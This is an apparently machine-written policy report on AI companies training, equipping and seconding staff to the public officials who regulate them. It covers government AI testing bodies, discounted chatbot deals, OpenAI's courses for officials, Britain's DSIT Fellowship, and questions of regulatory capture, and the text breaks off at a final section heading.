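# When AI companies train the officials who will oversee them

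## Who oversees AI companies, and what do they need to learn?

AI companies train public officials in how AI systems work and how to use them in an office. They also supply software and templates, and technology companies lend governments their own staff. Governments accept the help because they are short of people who understand the technology. Some of the officials who receive it also write, enforce or advise on the rules that the same companies must follow. Scholars of regulation have long asked whether a regulator who learns a subject from an industry will judge that industry as the public would want.

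How much this training matters depends on which officials take part. Someone in a benefits office who learns to draft letters with a chatbot has no say over the company that made it, but seven kinds of official do, though their powers differ widely.

| Official | Power over an AI company | What the job requires them to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcers, such as staff of the EU AI Office or lawyers at the US Federal Trade Commission | Demand documents, investigate, seek fines or binding orders | Which records to ask for, and whether they support the company's claims |
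| Staff of government AI testing bodies | Test the models that companies agree to share, and report the results | Whether a test really measures the danger in question |
| Policy civil servants | Draft rules, standards and guidance, and advise ministers | Which harms a rule should cover, and what compliance would cost |
| Legislators' aides | No formal power, but they draft bills and prepare questions for hearings | Whether a lobbyist's technical objection to a bill is true |
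| State attorneys general in the US | Sue under state law, often consumer-protection law, and demand documents beforehand | Whether a product caused harm, and what the company knew |
| Judges | Decide such suits, order disclosure, uphold or strike down rules | Whether the expert evidence is sound |
| Procurement officers | Choose what government buys, and on what terms | Whether the product does what the seller promises |

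The officials with power over AI companies are often not the ones with technical knowledge. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block two models made by the AI company Anthropic, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government's testing centre seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, with little effect on the outcome. The officials whose understanding of a model matters most at a given moment may therefore not have technical jobs.

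### The main oversight bodies in late 2026

The United States has no general AI regulator. Its specialist body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. It concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also has to be industry's main point of contact in government, help companies develop voluntary standards, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The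 centre must therefore both test AI companies and promote their interests, whether or not those companies also train its staff.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Transformer reported that the British budget was nearly six times as large, apparently because it counted a loan from a federal technology fund. It also reported that the British body had more than three times the staff, which would mean the US centre has a few dozen people.

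The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer links this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) identifies NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as the acting head. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

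The centre formally answers to the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff now report to a White House office under a recent, informal arrangement. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Some critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect that closeness to the president will bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House has also set up a Super Intelligence Force to lead on AI, but Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence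 Force* that it has no statutory authority.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, does similar work on a larger scale. It reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors. Several other senior figures came from the AI industry. Jade Leung, who was appointed vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), once led the governance team at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

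AISI cannot make a company do anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to obtain a model and relies on developers' goodwill. The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also lists model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, along with independent checks on safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. Still, AISI can have some effect without legal powers. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that AISI had discovered, and none that the American centre had.

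The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes its mandate as much broader and stronger than those of the British, American and Japanese institutes, none of which had regulatory powers. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. National authorities enforce many of the Act's rules on particular uses of AI, such as hiring. The Office also does much of the work of a testing institute, with an AI safety unit and its own evaluations. Its staff's beliefs about AI risk can therefore influence binding decisions, whereas a mistaken belief at AISI or CAISSI affects a company only if another official acts on it.

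### The information gap

A company that builds a frontier model, one of the most capable systems of its time, knows what data went into it, how training went, and what internal tests found. It also knows what its unreleased models can do. An outside official knows what the company publishes or chooses to share, and what outside testing can reveal.

According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), even researchers at AISI, one of the best-connected regulators, do not receive information about how companies train and create the top models. The institute itself claims "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. Both accounts can be true if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details. Either way, the companies decide how much to disclose.

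Oversight also requires skills that are in short supply. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, sought AI research engineers, cybersecurity experts, computational biologists and measurement specialists. Their projects included attacking AI agents to find weaknesses, looking for ways to detect hidden backdoors, and estimating the statistical uncertainty in test scores. Few people can do this work, and companies pay them far more than governments do. At AISI, staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. An attorney general's office or a court has much less to attract them with.

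A course can improve officials' skills, but it can't give them access to company information. An investigator who has learned how companies test for dangerous biological knowledge will ask better questions, but still needs a legal power or the company's consent to see results that the company withholds. When access depends on consent, officials have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, no matter who trains them.

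*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites earlier legal scholarship on how agencies that lack authority, expertise and resources must turn to experts in the regulated industry for guidance. Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should mostly avoid writing special rules for new technology and leave disputes to general law, such as the law of fraud and negligence. That would leave fewer specialist regulators to train, but it would rely more on judges, who would also need teaching to work out what an AI system did and whether its maker took reasonable care.

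### Courses, secondments and toolkits

Company help comes in three forms. A course is organised teaching, from an hour online to a programme lasting months. A secondment is a temporary posting to another organisation during which the person remains employed by their home organisation. A toolkit is a set of software, templates, checklists or test methods for officials to use. Government bodies can also supply toolkits. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's tools.

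The content of the training matters as much as its form. Tool training teaches officials to use an AI product in their own work. For example, procurement staff might spend an afternoon learning to summarise long bids with a chatbot. They would get better at their jobs and more familiar with one company's product, but would learn little about how to tell whether that company's safety claims are accurate. Oversight training teaches officials to judge, test or regulate AI systems and their makers. In one such workshop, investigators might compare a company's published safety report with the underlying test records and look for results that the report left out.

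A company has a commercial reason to offer tool training, since trainees may later become customers. Its reasons for offering oversight training are more mixed, because it may want regulators to be competent but may also want them to share its view of which dangers matter. One course can include both kinds of training, so a course's title is a poor guide to what it teaches.

Secondment differs from the revolving door, in which people leave a company to work for government, or the reverse. Leung's move from OpenAI to AISI and Burns's brief move from Anthropic to CAISI are examples of the revolving door. Someone who changes employer can cut the financial tie. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, sold his Anthropic shares after he joined. A secondee cannot cut the tie in the same way, because the company still employs them and expects them back. But a secondee's tie to the company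 is easier to see than a former employee's loyalties or hopes of a later job.

Some cases fall between the two. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford step out of particular decisions. He would have served both organisations at once without being on loan from either.

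### What counts as regulatory capture

This danger is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The idea comes mainly from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson). Stigler had in mind firms that use the state to keep out competitors. On this view, a company may welcome rules that burden newcomers more than they burden the company.

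Ernesto Dal Bó's survey *Regulatory Capture* (2006) defines capture broadly as any process by which special interests influence what the state does, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. Almost any successful lobbying would fit the broad definition. Later writers have added ways that capture can happen without a bribe or job offer, including through shared identity (cultural capture) and through control over what a regulator gets to know (information capture). A training course would most plausibly lead to capture in these ways.

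The idea of capture is so flexible that people can apply it to any decision they dislike. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest is in the case at hand, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry's actions caused the shift. A regulator's agreement with a company is not enough to show capture, since the company may be right.

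CAISI illustrates how demanding this is. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. The centre's web page does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt either came slightly later or was not total. The public has an interest in knowing how safe widely used systems are, and losing those reports is a shift away from that interest. But the order came from the administration, and the Associated Press notes that OpenAI, one of the companies with most at stake, was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That looks more like political control than capture by industry, unless evidence emerges that companies asked for the halt.

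When a company trains officials, the hard part of identifying capture is again likely to be showing that the training caused a change in policy. If an agency stops testing for some danger a year after its staff attend a company's workshop, the workshop might have changed their minds, but a new minister might also have changed their orders, or better evidence might have shown that the danger was small. Showing capture would require knowing what the staff believed before the workshop, what it taught them, and what comparable officials who never attended went on to do.

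## What do AI companies teach public officials?

Most of the training AI companies give public officials comes with a software deal, and nearly all of it teaches them to use the company's own product. Little of it is for people who oversee AI companies, and the sessions for lawmakers and their staff also teach product use.

### The access deals

In September 2026 OpenAI agreed new terms with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US federal government. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), agencies pay no ChatGPT licence fee, usually $15 per user per month, and half the normal price for what their staff use. The terms run from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. State, local and tribal governments can also buy on these terms, which makes about 23 million public workers eligible. GSA lists the legislative and judicial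 branches as eligible buyers, so the offer extends to congressional aides and federal judges.

Those 23 million are people who could have access. More than one million government employees already had it under earlier agreements, and far fewer have taken a course. The agreement promises webinars, setup help, and an expanded Government Academy to make public servants "confident AI users", but OpenAI's announcement has no target for how many people the Academy will teach.

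The agreement also covers people who defend government computer networks. Every verified government body can use Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's service for cyber defenders, at half price and with training. Those that want to write and test attacks themselves must apply for a second service, Daybreak Red, and pay full price. The Daybreak Blue training could teach officials more about a dangerous capability than anything else in the deal, because someone who has used a model to find security flaws has some idea of what an attacker could do with it. But the training is meant to help agencies protect their own systems, and defenders can do that well without checking OpenAI's claims about its safeguards.

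The first federal offer, in August 2025, was simpler. Each executive agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1, according to OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025). Staff also got introductory courses, an online community for government users, and sessions run with two consulting firms, Slalom and Boston Consulting Group. Laura Stanton, a GSA official, explained that agencies had wanted to "try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition". The 2026 deal reaches many more people, but a federal agency whose staff learned to use ChatGPT under the $1 offer will probably pay more under the new one. An agency with 10,000 users avoids $1.8 million a year in standard licence fees, but it now pays for each use.

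Other companies have made similar offers. The table gives the terms as of late November 2026, taken from GSA's *Buy SI* price list. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI.

| Company and product | Price | Ends | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | 40% off usage | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
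| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off usage | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| xAI, Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

Google still charges its promotional price. The company has extended the offer more than once, most recently in November, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). GSA has a separate agreement with Microsoft for discounts on Microsoft 365, the Copilot assistant and the Azure cloud. Amazon sells agencies access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through its cloud service Bedrock.

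Several of these deals include help for staff. When xAI joined the scheme, it promised introductory training and later "custom enablement", according to GSA (2025). Anthropic's first agreement, which GSA (2025) announced for all three branches, came with technical support. In October 2026 the company added a programme to help agencies get more use out of Claude. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude. It says little about what the new programme will teach, but notes that private customers already use similar ones. A programme designed for business customers is unlikely to include lessons on how to regulate the vendor.

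In June 2026, the Governor of California (2026) announced that state agencies could buy Claude at half the normal price per user, with free training for their workers. Local governments can buy it at the same price, and Claude became the first AI assistant available across the whole state government (Constantin, 2026, *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price*). At the time, the federal government was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. California also regulates the company through a 2025 law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

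The main training offer in Britain is Google's. The UK government's *New Google partnership* describes an aim to train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital skills and AI by 2030, alongside an agreement with Google Cloud to help replace old government computer systems. The training is free, according to AI Magazine's *Google Cloud & the UK Government's £400bn Investment in AI*. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a Google conference that officials would gain the skills they need "to use this technology". He linked the plan to a government target for more digital experts in the civil service. Google and the government have described the training as a way to modernise services, though a course in cloud computing could also make officials better judges of technology suppliers in general. The 100,000 figure is an ambition for 2030 rather than a count of civil servants trained so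 far.

### Workshops for officials and lawmakers

OpenAI also teaches in person. In July 2026 it held a "Build a Bot" workshop in Canberra for 60 public servants. *OpenAI runs AI workshop for public servants in Canberra* (Tarre, 2026) reports that participants brought problems from their own jobs and used ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build early versions of tools for drafting, research and coordination. OpenAI's technical staff helped them, and afterwards offered two question sessions and personal coaching for up to three individuals or teams. The workshop covered privacy and the need for people to make the final decisions. Brent Thomas, who deals with government on the rules for AI as OpenAI's head of policy in Australia, spoke for the company about the workshop. It introduced OpenAI to government staff, although nothing in Tarre's account suggests that they discussed regulation.

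A month earlier, OpenAI had run a session in Brussels, where the EU makes its AI rules. OpenAI Academy (2026) published the materials under the title "Practical resources for EU policymakers". The session consisted of about two hours of teaching and questions, followed by a reception. The sample ChatGPT prompts were for writing a persuasive policy pitch, analysing regional spending, preparing questions on space policy and drafting a reply to citizens in French. One was for writing oversight questions that a Member of the European Parliament could use, but the questions were about EU infrastructure money.

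It is uncertain whether any officials took part in the Brussels session. OpenAI wrote the materials for officials and mentions in-person attendees on its page, but gives no guest list or attendance figure. The attendees could have been officials, lobbyists or consultants, since all of them work on EU policy in Brussels. There is no sign that EU AI Office staff took part. OpenAI seems to have adapted the session from an American one, since it still invites readers of the page to help shape resources for "congressional staff across the country".

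American lawmakers and their aides have had more attention. On 7 January 2026 OpenAI Academy ran a hands-on session for legislators from both parties in Mississippi's Capitol. Future Caucus (2026), the network of young lawmakers that organised it, presented it partly as preparation for setting standards on how AI is "both adopted and governed". Two days later OpenAI and the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, held a one-hour briefing for chiefs of staff and directors. In its invitation, *CMF/OpenAI ChatGPT Senior Staff Briefing*, the foundation promised examples of what ChatGPT does well and advice on "appropriate use policies" for attendees' teams.

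That advice gives OpenAI a small part in a kind of rule-making. A congressional office's policy determines which AI products its aides may use and what information they may enter, and at the briefing one of the suppliers helped managers think about that policy. The policy applies only within the office, but a supplier wants offices to permit its product, and an independent adviser would have less reason to care.

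In November 2025 the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown, formed an AI task force in partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft and other developers. According to the Utah Attorney General, it will identify new problems, develop "basic safeguards that AI developers should follow", and give attorneys general a permanent forum to coordinate. The Attorney General Alliance, which helps run the task force, is a non-profit forum where attorneys general discuss policy and enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025).

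The task force could influence enforcers more directly than any of the workshops, even though it is not a course. The companies are partners in the task force, which will write down what careful AI developers do, and an attorney general who later sues one of them may have to argue about the same question. The companies do know more than prosecutors about some aspects of building safeguards. The two founders were also hardly deferential to the industry when they started the task force, since both had joined the successful campaign to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a federal budget bill. The companies' influence will depend on who drafts the safeguards, which the founding announcement doesn't specify.

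### What one course contains

OpenAI's basic course for officials is ChatGPT for Government 101. Bryan Petzold and David Sperry presented it online in October 2025. OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT for Government 101* lists them as "AI Adoption Managers" at the company. The course is for beginners and people with some experience, and its stated aim is to reduce routine work such as emails and paperwork. OpenAI's exercise guide, also titled *ChatGPT for Government 101*, gives the start time of each part of the recording and the prompts that go with it.

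| Part of the recording | Exercise | Type of training |
|---|---|---|
| 4:40–6:18, learning with ChatGPT | Explain a new assistance programme to the public in five short points | Tool |
| 6:18–8:01, reading files | Summarise an auditor's report on government use of AI | Tool |
| 8:02–10:42, speaking | Draft the opening of a speech on emergency services, then translate it into Spanish | Tool |
| 17:04–19:31, searching the web | Find and summarise the day's cybersecurity news | Tool |
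| 19:32–22:07, writing in Canvas, ChatGPT's document editor | Write a procedure for answering public records requests | Tool |

The guide has no exercise for the six minutes between the speech and the web search. The course description also mentions image recognition, personal settings and how to write prompts, so the presenters probably used that time to cover those topics, which would also be tool training.

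One of the exercises comes close to oversight. The user imagines working in a "federal oversight office" and preparing a briefing for its leaders on a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, about how agencies use and manage AI. The user then asks ChatGPT to reduce the report to two paragraphs. This teaches a useful office skill, but not one specific to oversight. An oversight course could have used the same report to have students examine which problems the auditors found, what evidence they had, and whether ChatGPT's summary left any of it out.

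Neither the exercise guide nor the course description mentions any risk from AI, including false answers, leaks of confidential data, and larger dangers such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, harm to children, and systems that act against their instructions. They also don't mention OpenAI's failures or any rival product. The presenters may have raised some of these points in the session, and a 25-minute introduction to office software would not normally cover all of them. But the written materials alone would not give an official a list of questions to ask about the company's safety.

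OpenAI's later courses do discuss some risks. OpenAI Academy's *Government (United States)* describes a November 2026 session for legislative staff that includes checking answers for accuracy, protecting sensitive information and keeping human judgement "at the center of the work". The State of Georgia's *ChatGPT 102*, a course for employees in the state's ChatGPT trial, goes further by explaining why the same question can produce different answers, how hidden instructions and settings change a model's behaviour, and what built-in protections exist against misuse. Someone who understood this would be harder to mislead with a single impressive demonstration. However, the course teaches employees to use ChatGPT safely without teaching them to test whether the protections work.

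These courses mainly cover risks that a careful user can manage by checking the AI's answers, removing personal data and following the office's policy. They hardly cover risks that only the developer can reduce, such as a flaw in the model itself.

### How many courses are for people with power over AI companies?

In late November 2026, OpenAI Academy's catalogue *OpenAI for Government* held 26 items, including videos, guides, sets of prompts and blog posts. Three are for legislative or congressional staff and five are for procurement staff. The rest are mostly for general employees and their managers, including some on performance reviews, document drafting and freedom-of-information requests. Elsewhere in its government section, OpenAI Academy offers guides for Army mechanics, transport soldiers and supply units. None of the 26 items is about judging the safety of an AI system or investigating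 the company that made it.

The session closest to oversight covers how to measure whether an AI trial is worth the money. Its topics include recording performance before the trial, measuring changes in time and quality, and counting the work of human review. It also includes advice to consider stopping projects that aren't worth the money. A procurement officer could use these methods to check OpenAI's own claims about time saved, but they would not help much with claims about safety.

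One of the procurement posts recommends using ChatGPT to research the market before an agency writes its requirements. If the agency is buying AI, an officer who follows that advice will be using one seller's product to survey its competitors. Another post provides a ChatGPT "bootcamp" on the government's new purchasing rules, so officers learn the rules for dealing with suppliers partly through a supplier's software. Both posts may give good advice, and ChatGPT may describe rival products fairly, but an agency would want to check the results against another source.

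Including events outside the catalogue, OpenAI held at least six sessions in 2026 for people who make, apply or advise on the law. They were the Mississippi workshop, the January briefing for senior congressional staff, the Brussels session, a September webinar for government lawyers, and two introductory webinars for legislative staff that OpenAI published in November. None was specifically for judges, or for staff of an AI regulator or government testing body. The webinar for lawyers, OpenAI Academy's *AI for Government Legal Professionals* (2026), may have included some who bring cases against technology companies, but it was about how to work faster "without losing precision". All six sessions taught people to use ChatGPT or similar tools, according to their descriptions.

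The audiences also seem small. OpenAI's online community for US government staff has 2,340 members, about one for every 10,000 eligible workers. *ChatGPT for Government 101* (Petzold, Oliphant and Sperry, 2025), a course page, shows 3,800 views for the exercise guide and 11,500 for a set of prompts for government leaders. Live sessions and private training for particular agencies would add to these numbers, but the evidence suggests that many more officials have the software than have taken a course in it. Any influence the companies gain probably comes more from everyday use than from teaching.

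### Familiarity and dependence

General product training could still affect oversight. Officials may treat one company's product as the norm for AI, and their agencies may come to rely on a supplier that the state also has to regulate.

There is some evidence that congressional staff have become familiar with one company's product. In 2023 the House gave 40 ChatGPT licences to aides from both parties, and Quartz (2026) attributes ChatGPT's lead in congressional offices to that early start. Marci Harris, whose POPVOX Foundation trains congressional staff, compared the name ChatGPT to Kleenex, a brand name that many Americans use for any tissue. The Next Web reports her comparison and says OpenAI strengthened its position by helping to run training for senior staff. OpenAI also spent $1 million on lobbying in Washington in the first quarter of 2026, 82.5% more than a year earlier.

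ChatGPT became the usual choice well before the January 2026 briefing, so the training may have reinforced a habit but can't have created it. A habit of buying ChatGPT also doesn't show that aides go easy on OpenAI when they draft a bill. Regular use might even make them more sceptical, because they see the product make mistakes. But it might also mislead them about other dangers, because an aide who knows AI as a drafting assistant has seen almost nothing of what a skilled attacker can do with the same model.

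Dependence has more to do with money and working habits. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes federal agencies as contending with "dependency on promotional pricing". Anthropic charged $1 per user before it began charging by use, and the research firm Gartner warns that customers find such bills hard to predict. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits. An agency could also change supplier, since the new OpenAI and Anthropic deals have no minimum spend and the price list includes several competitors.

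Training can make it harder to switch to another company's model. OpenAI's second course for officials, ChatGPT for Government 102, teaches them to turn single questions into repeatable procedures with features such as Projects and Connectors. Other training materials show how to build custom versions of ChatGPT for records requests or editing. Clear prompting is useful with any company's model, but a team that has built its procedures around one company's features would have to rebuild some of them if it switched. After a year or two, the cost of switching could be well above the price of the licences.

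So far, dependence has not stopped the US government from acting against a supplier. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 and is still fighting the company in court. The Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models the same year. But civilian agencies kept buying from the company, and weekly use of Claude for Government has grown about eightfold since February. One federal security team used Mythos, a model that Commerce had blocked, to find and repair a flaw that could have let an attacker take over a critical system. A similar order now would disrupt the work of many more officials, and some of them would have good reasons to argue against it.

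## How do technology company employees come to work inside government?

Governments also borrow staff from technology companies, as they have long done from banks and accountancy firms. An employee on secondment works beside officials for months, reads their drafts and learns how they reach decisions, so a secondment could influence policy more than an afternoon's course could. Britain has a standing scheme that places outside experts in policy teams. The United States has a newer scheme whose partners include AI companies, and it is meant to keep those companies' staff out of policymaking posts.

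### The DSIT Fellowship

Until July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT, led British policy on AI. It has taken secondees since 2023, when it was still working out how to add people from industry to the academics it had recruited (DSIT, 2023). For 2026/27, the fourth year of its secondment scheme, it advertised 33 placements, eight of them in AI.

Fellows join a policy team part-time for 12 months and keep their job with their home employer, according to DSIT's brochure for applicants. A year earlier, DSIT (2025) asked for two to three days a week. Applicants write up to 300 words on why they are suitable, then have a "matching conversation" with the team that might host them. The advertised placements are starting points, because the fellow and the team design the work together. This arrangement is sensible when officials don't yet know what an expert could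 do for them, but it also gives a company's employee some say over which government problems to work on.

Every applicant must have a direct link to one of nine partner bodies. Eight are academies or professional societies, such as the Royal Society and the British Computer Society, and the ninth is techUK, the trade body for British technology companies. An AI company's employee would most likely qualify through techUK. techUK's *DSIT opportunities* advertised the 25 places available in 2025 as offering fellows "a front-row seat at the heart of national decision-making".

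DSIT refunds the employer for the fellow's time, but only up to what a civil servant at the same level would earn. Suppose a company pays an engineer £200,000 a year, the equivalent civil servant earns £70,000, and the engineer spends half the week in government. The company pays £100,000 for that half and gets £35,000 back, so it contributes £65,000 to the government's work. DSIT describes the scheme to employers as "zero-cost", which is true for many universities but probably not for an AI lab.

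The department tells employers that their fellow will come back with contacts across the civil service, a better understanding of regulation, and knowledge of how to "feed into policy work effectively". A university would benefit from this too, but an AI company has more money at stake in what the policy says.

Three of the 2026/27 placements bear directly on rules that AI companies care about:

- **Frontier AI.** The fellow helps the government's chief scientific adviser judge what current models can do, where the technology is heading and how to prepare for it. The work includes contributing to policy on AI risks led by AISI. Someone on loan from a leading AI developer would know the subject better than almost any other applicant, but would be helping to judge how dangerous their own employer's products are. DSIT wants the resulting advice to be "independent".
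- **Copyright.** The fellow explains to officials how advances in AI, particularly autonomous agents, affect copyright law. Applicants need a background in frontier AI and expertise in preparing data, while legal knowledge is optional. The advertisement opens by calling copyright "a significant constraint" on training general-purpose AI in Britain, which is how a developer might put it. But DSIT also advertised for an adviser from the creative industries to join the same team, and the government no longer has a preferred option on the issue.
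- **AI regulatory reform.** The fellow helps to set up the AI Growth Lab, a proposed "sandbox" in which companies could deploy, under supervision, AI products that existing regulation holds back. The host team is preparing legislation for it. An employee of a company with such a product would know exactly where a rule gets in the way, and would have a reason to treat the rule as a barrier rather than a protection.

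Another fellow would advise on buying and running public supercomputers, a programme with up to £2 billion to spend by 2030. Chip makers and cloud companies have a commercial interest in those choices.

There is no public evidence that an AI lab's employee has held one of these posts. DSIT's recruitment brochure profiles three earlier fellows. Keri Wong of University College London worked on a study of childhood and adolescence. Andy Harrison of QinetiQ, a defence technology company, joined the data protection policy team to bring it "practical AI expertise". Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth developed ways to measure harms from AI. DSIT chose these fellows for the brochure, so they may not be typical, but they fit a scheme that draws heavily on universities.

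A posting can also change after it begins. Khan joined a central team on AI risk, then moved to AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute) when the department reorganised. This raised no difficulty because Khan was an academic, but a developer's employee who made the same move would have ended up inside the body that tests their employer's models, without anyone having selected them for that job.

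A much larger reorganisation followed in July 2026, when the prime minister broke up DSIT. AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and AISI all moved to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The fourth group of fellows was due to start that autumn, but it is unclear whether they did, or in which departments.

### Secondees from two institutes and an AI company

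Other organisations have placed staff in DSIT, apparently outside the Fellowship. Shone (2026) identified three in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, an investigation for the news site openDemocracy. They are the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a think tank and consulting organisation founded by the former prime minister; the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation in Oxford founded by Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle; and Faculty, which sells AI software and consultancy, including to the government.

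Tom Westgarth, a senior policy adviser at TBI, joined DSIT in November 2024 and stayed for 11 months while TBI paid him. His LinkedIn page says he advised the government "on delivering" the AI Opportunities Action Plan, its main programme for AI. Shone describes this as a key role in drafting the plan. The quoted words suggest Westgarth helped carry it out, though he may also have helped draft it, since he arrived about two months before the government published it. TBI told openDemocracy that the secondment was public knowledge because Westgarth had announced it at the time.

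Laura Gilbert founded the government's in-house AI team, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, and left her post in Downing Street in January 2025. She then returned to DSIT for about four months before becoming head of AI at TBI. Shone writes that TBI hired her and sent her straight back, but Gilbert says she came on secondment from the Ellison Institute to hand her team over to an interim successor. OpenUK's profile, *Dr Laura Gilbert*, lists her as an Ellison Institute employee who spent one day a week at TBI and another at DSIT.

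A handover like this can be useful, since a technical team may lose months if its founder leaves suddenly. But Britain has rules to stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues, and a secondment puts a former official back among those colleagues as an insider. openDemocracy calls this a potential loophole, though it does not report that Gilbert lobbied anyone.

During the 2024 election campaign, Faculty lent an employee to Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, for one day a week over two months. Labour declared the help as a donation worth £36,000, or at least £4,000 a day. In October 2024, after Kyle became technology secretary, Faculty sent a mid-level employee to his department for four months. It is not clear whether this was the same person.

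Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, from the education and housing departments rather than DSIT. openDemocracy's account doesn't show that the secondment helped Faculty win them. Working in government may have taught Faculty's employee what departments want to buy, but the company would also have learned this from its earlier public contracts.

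The government declined to tell openDemocracy what the Faculty employee had worked on. It defended secondments in general, saying that it made "no apologies for bringing cutting-edge expertise" into government from universities and industry, and that the usual ethics rules apply to every secondee. Jim Killock, director of the digital rights charity Open Rights Group, argued that such appointments help large technology companies lock Britain into dependence on them, and that the government should develop British open-source technology instead.

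### Government AI fellows funded by Meta

Meta has paid for AI experts from outside the company to work in government. It gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for a year-long fellowship that began in January 2026. The UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* names five fellows, four academics and a data scientist at the Turing Institute. Their projects include helping councils decide which roads and other infrastructure to repair first, and building AI tools that defence and security teams can run offline.

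None of the five has a job at Meta to go back to, so they have less reason to favour the company than a secondee would. Meta's influence comes through the terms of the fellowship, which is for work with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, gives Meta's own Llama models as an example in *Meta Backs $1 Million Initiative to Get UK's Best AI Talent* (Kaplan, 2025). He argues that government will own what the fellows build, can keep sensitive data on its own systems, and will avoid being tied to "closed AI model providers", which are Meta's competitors.

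These are advantages for a government, particularly in defence. The fellows also build tools and do not write regulations. But governments have to decide how to regulate downloadable models, which their makers cannot withdraw once they are public. A department that runs its services on such models will be more aware of the drawbacks of strict rules, which is what the company that funded the fellowship would like.

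### The US Tech Force

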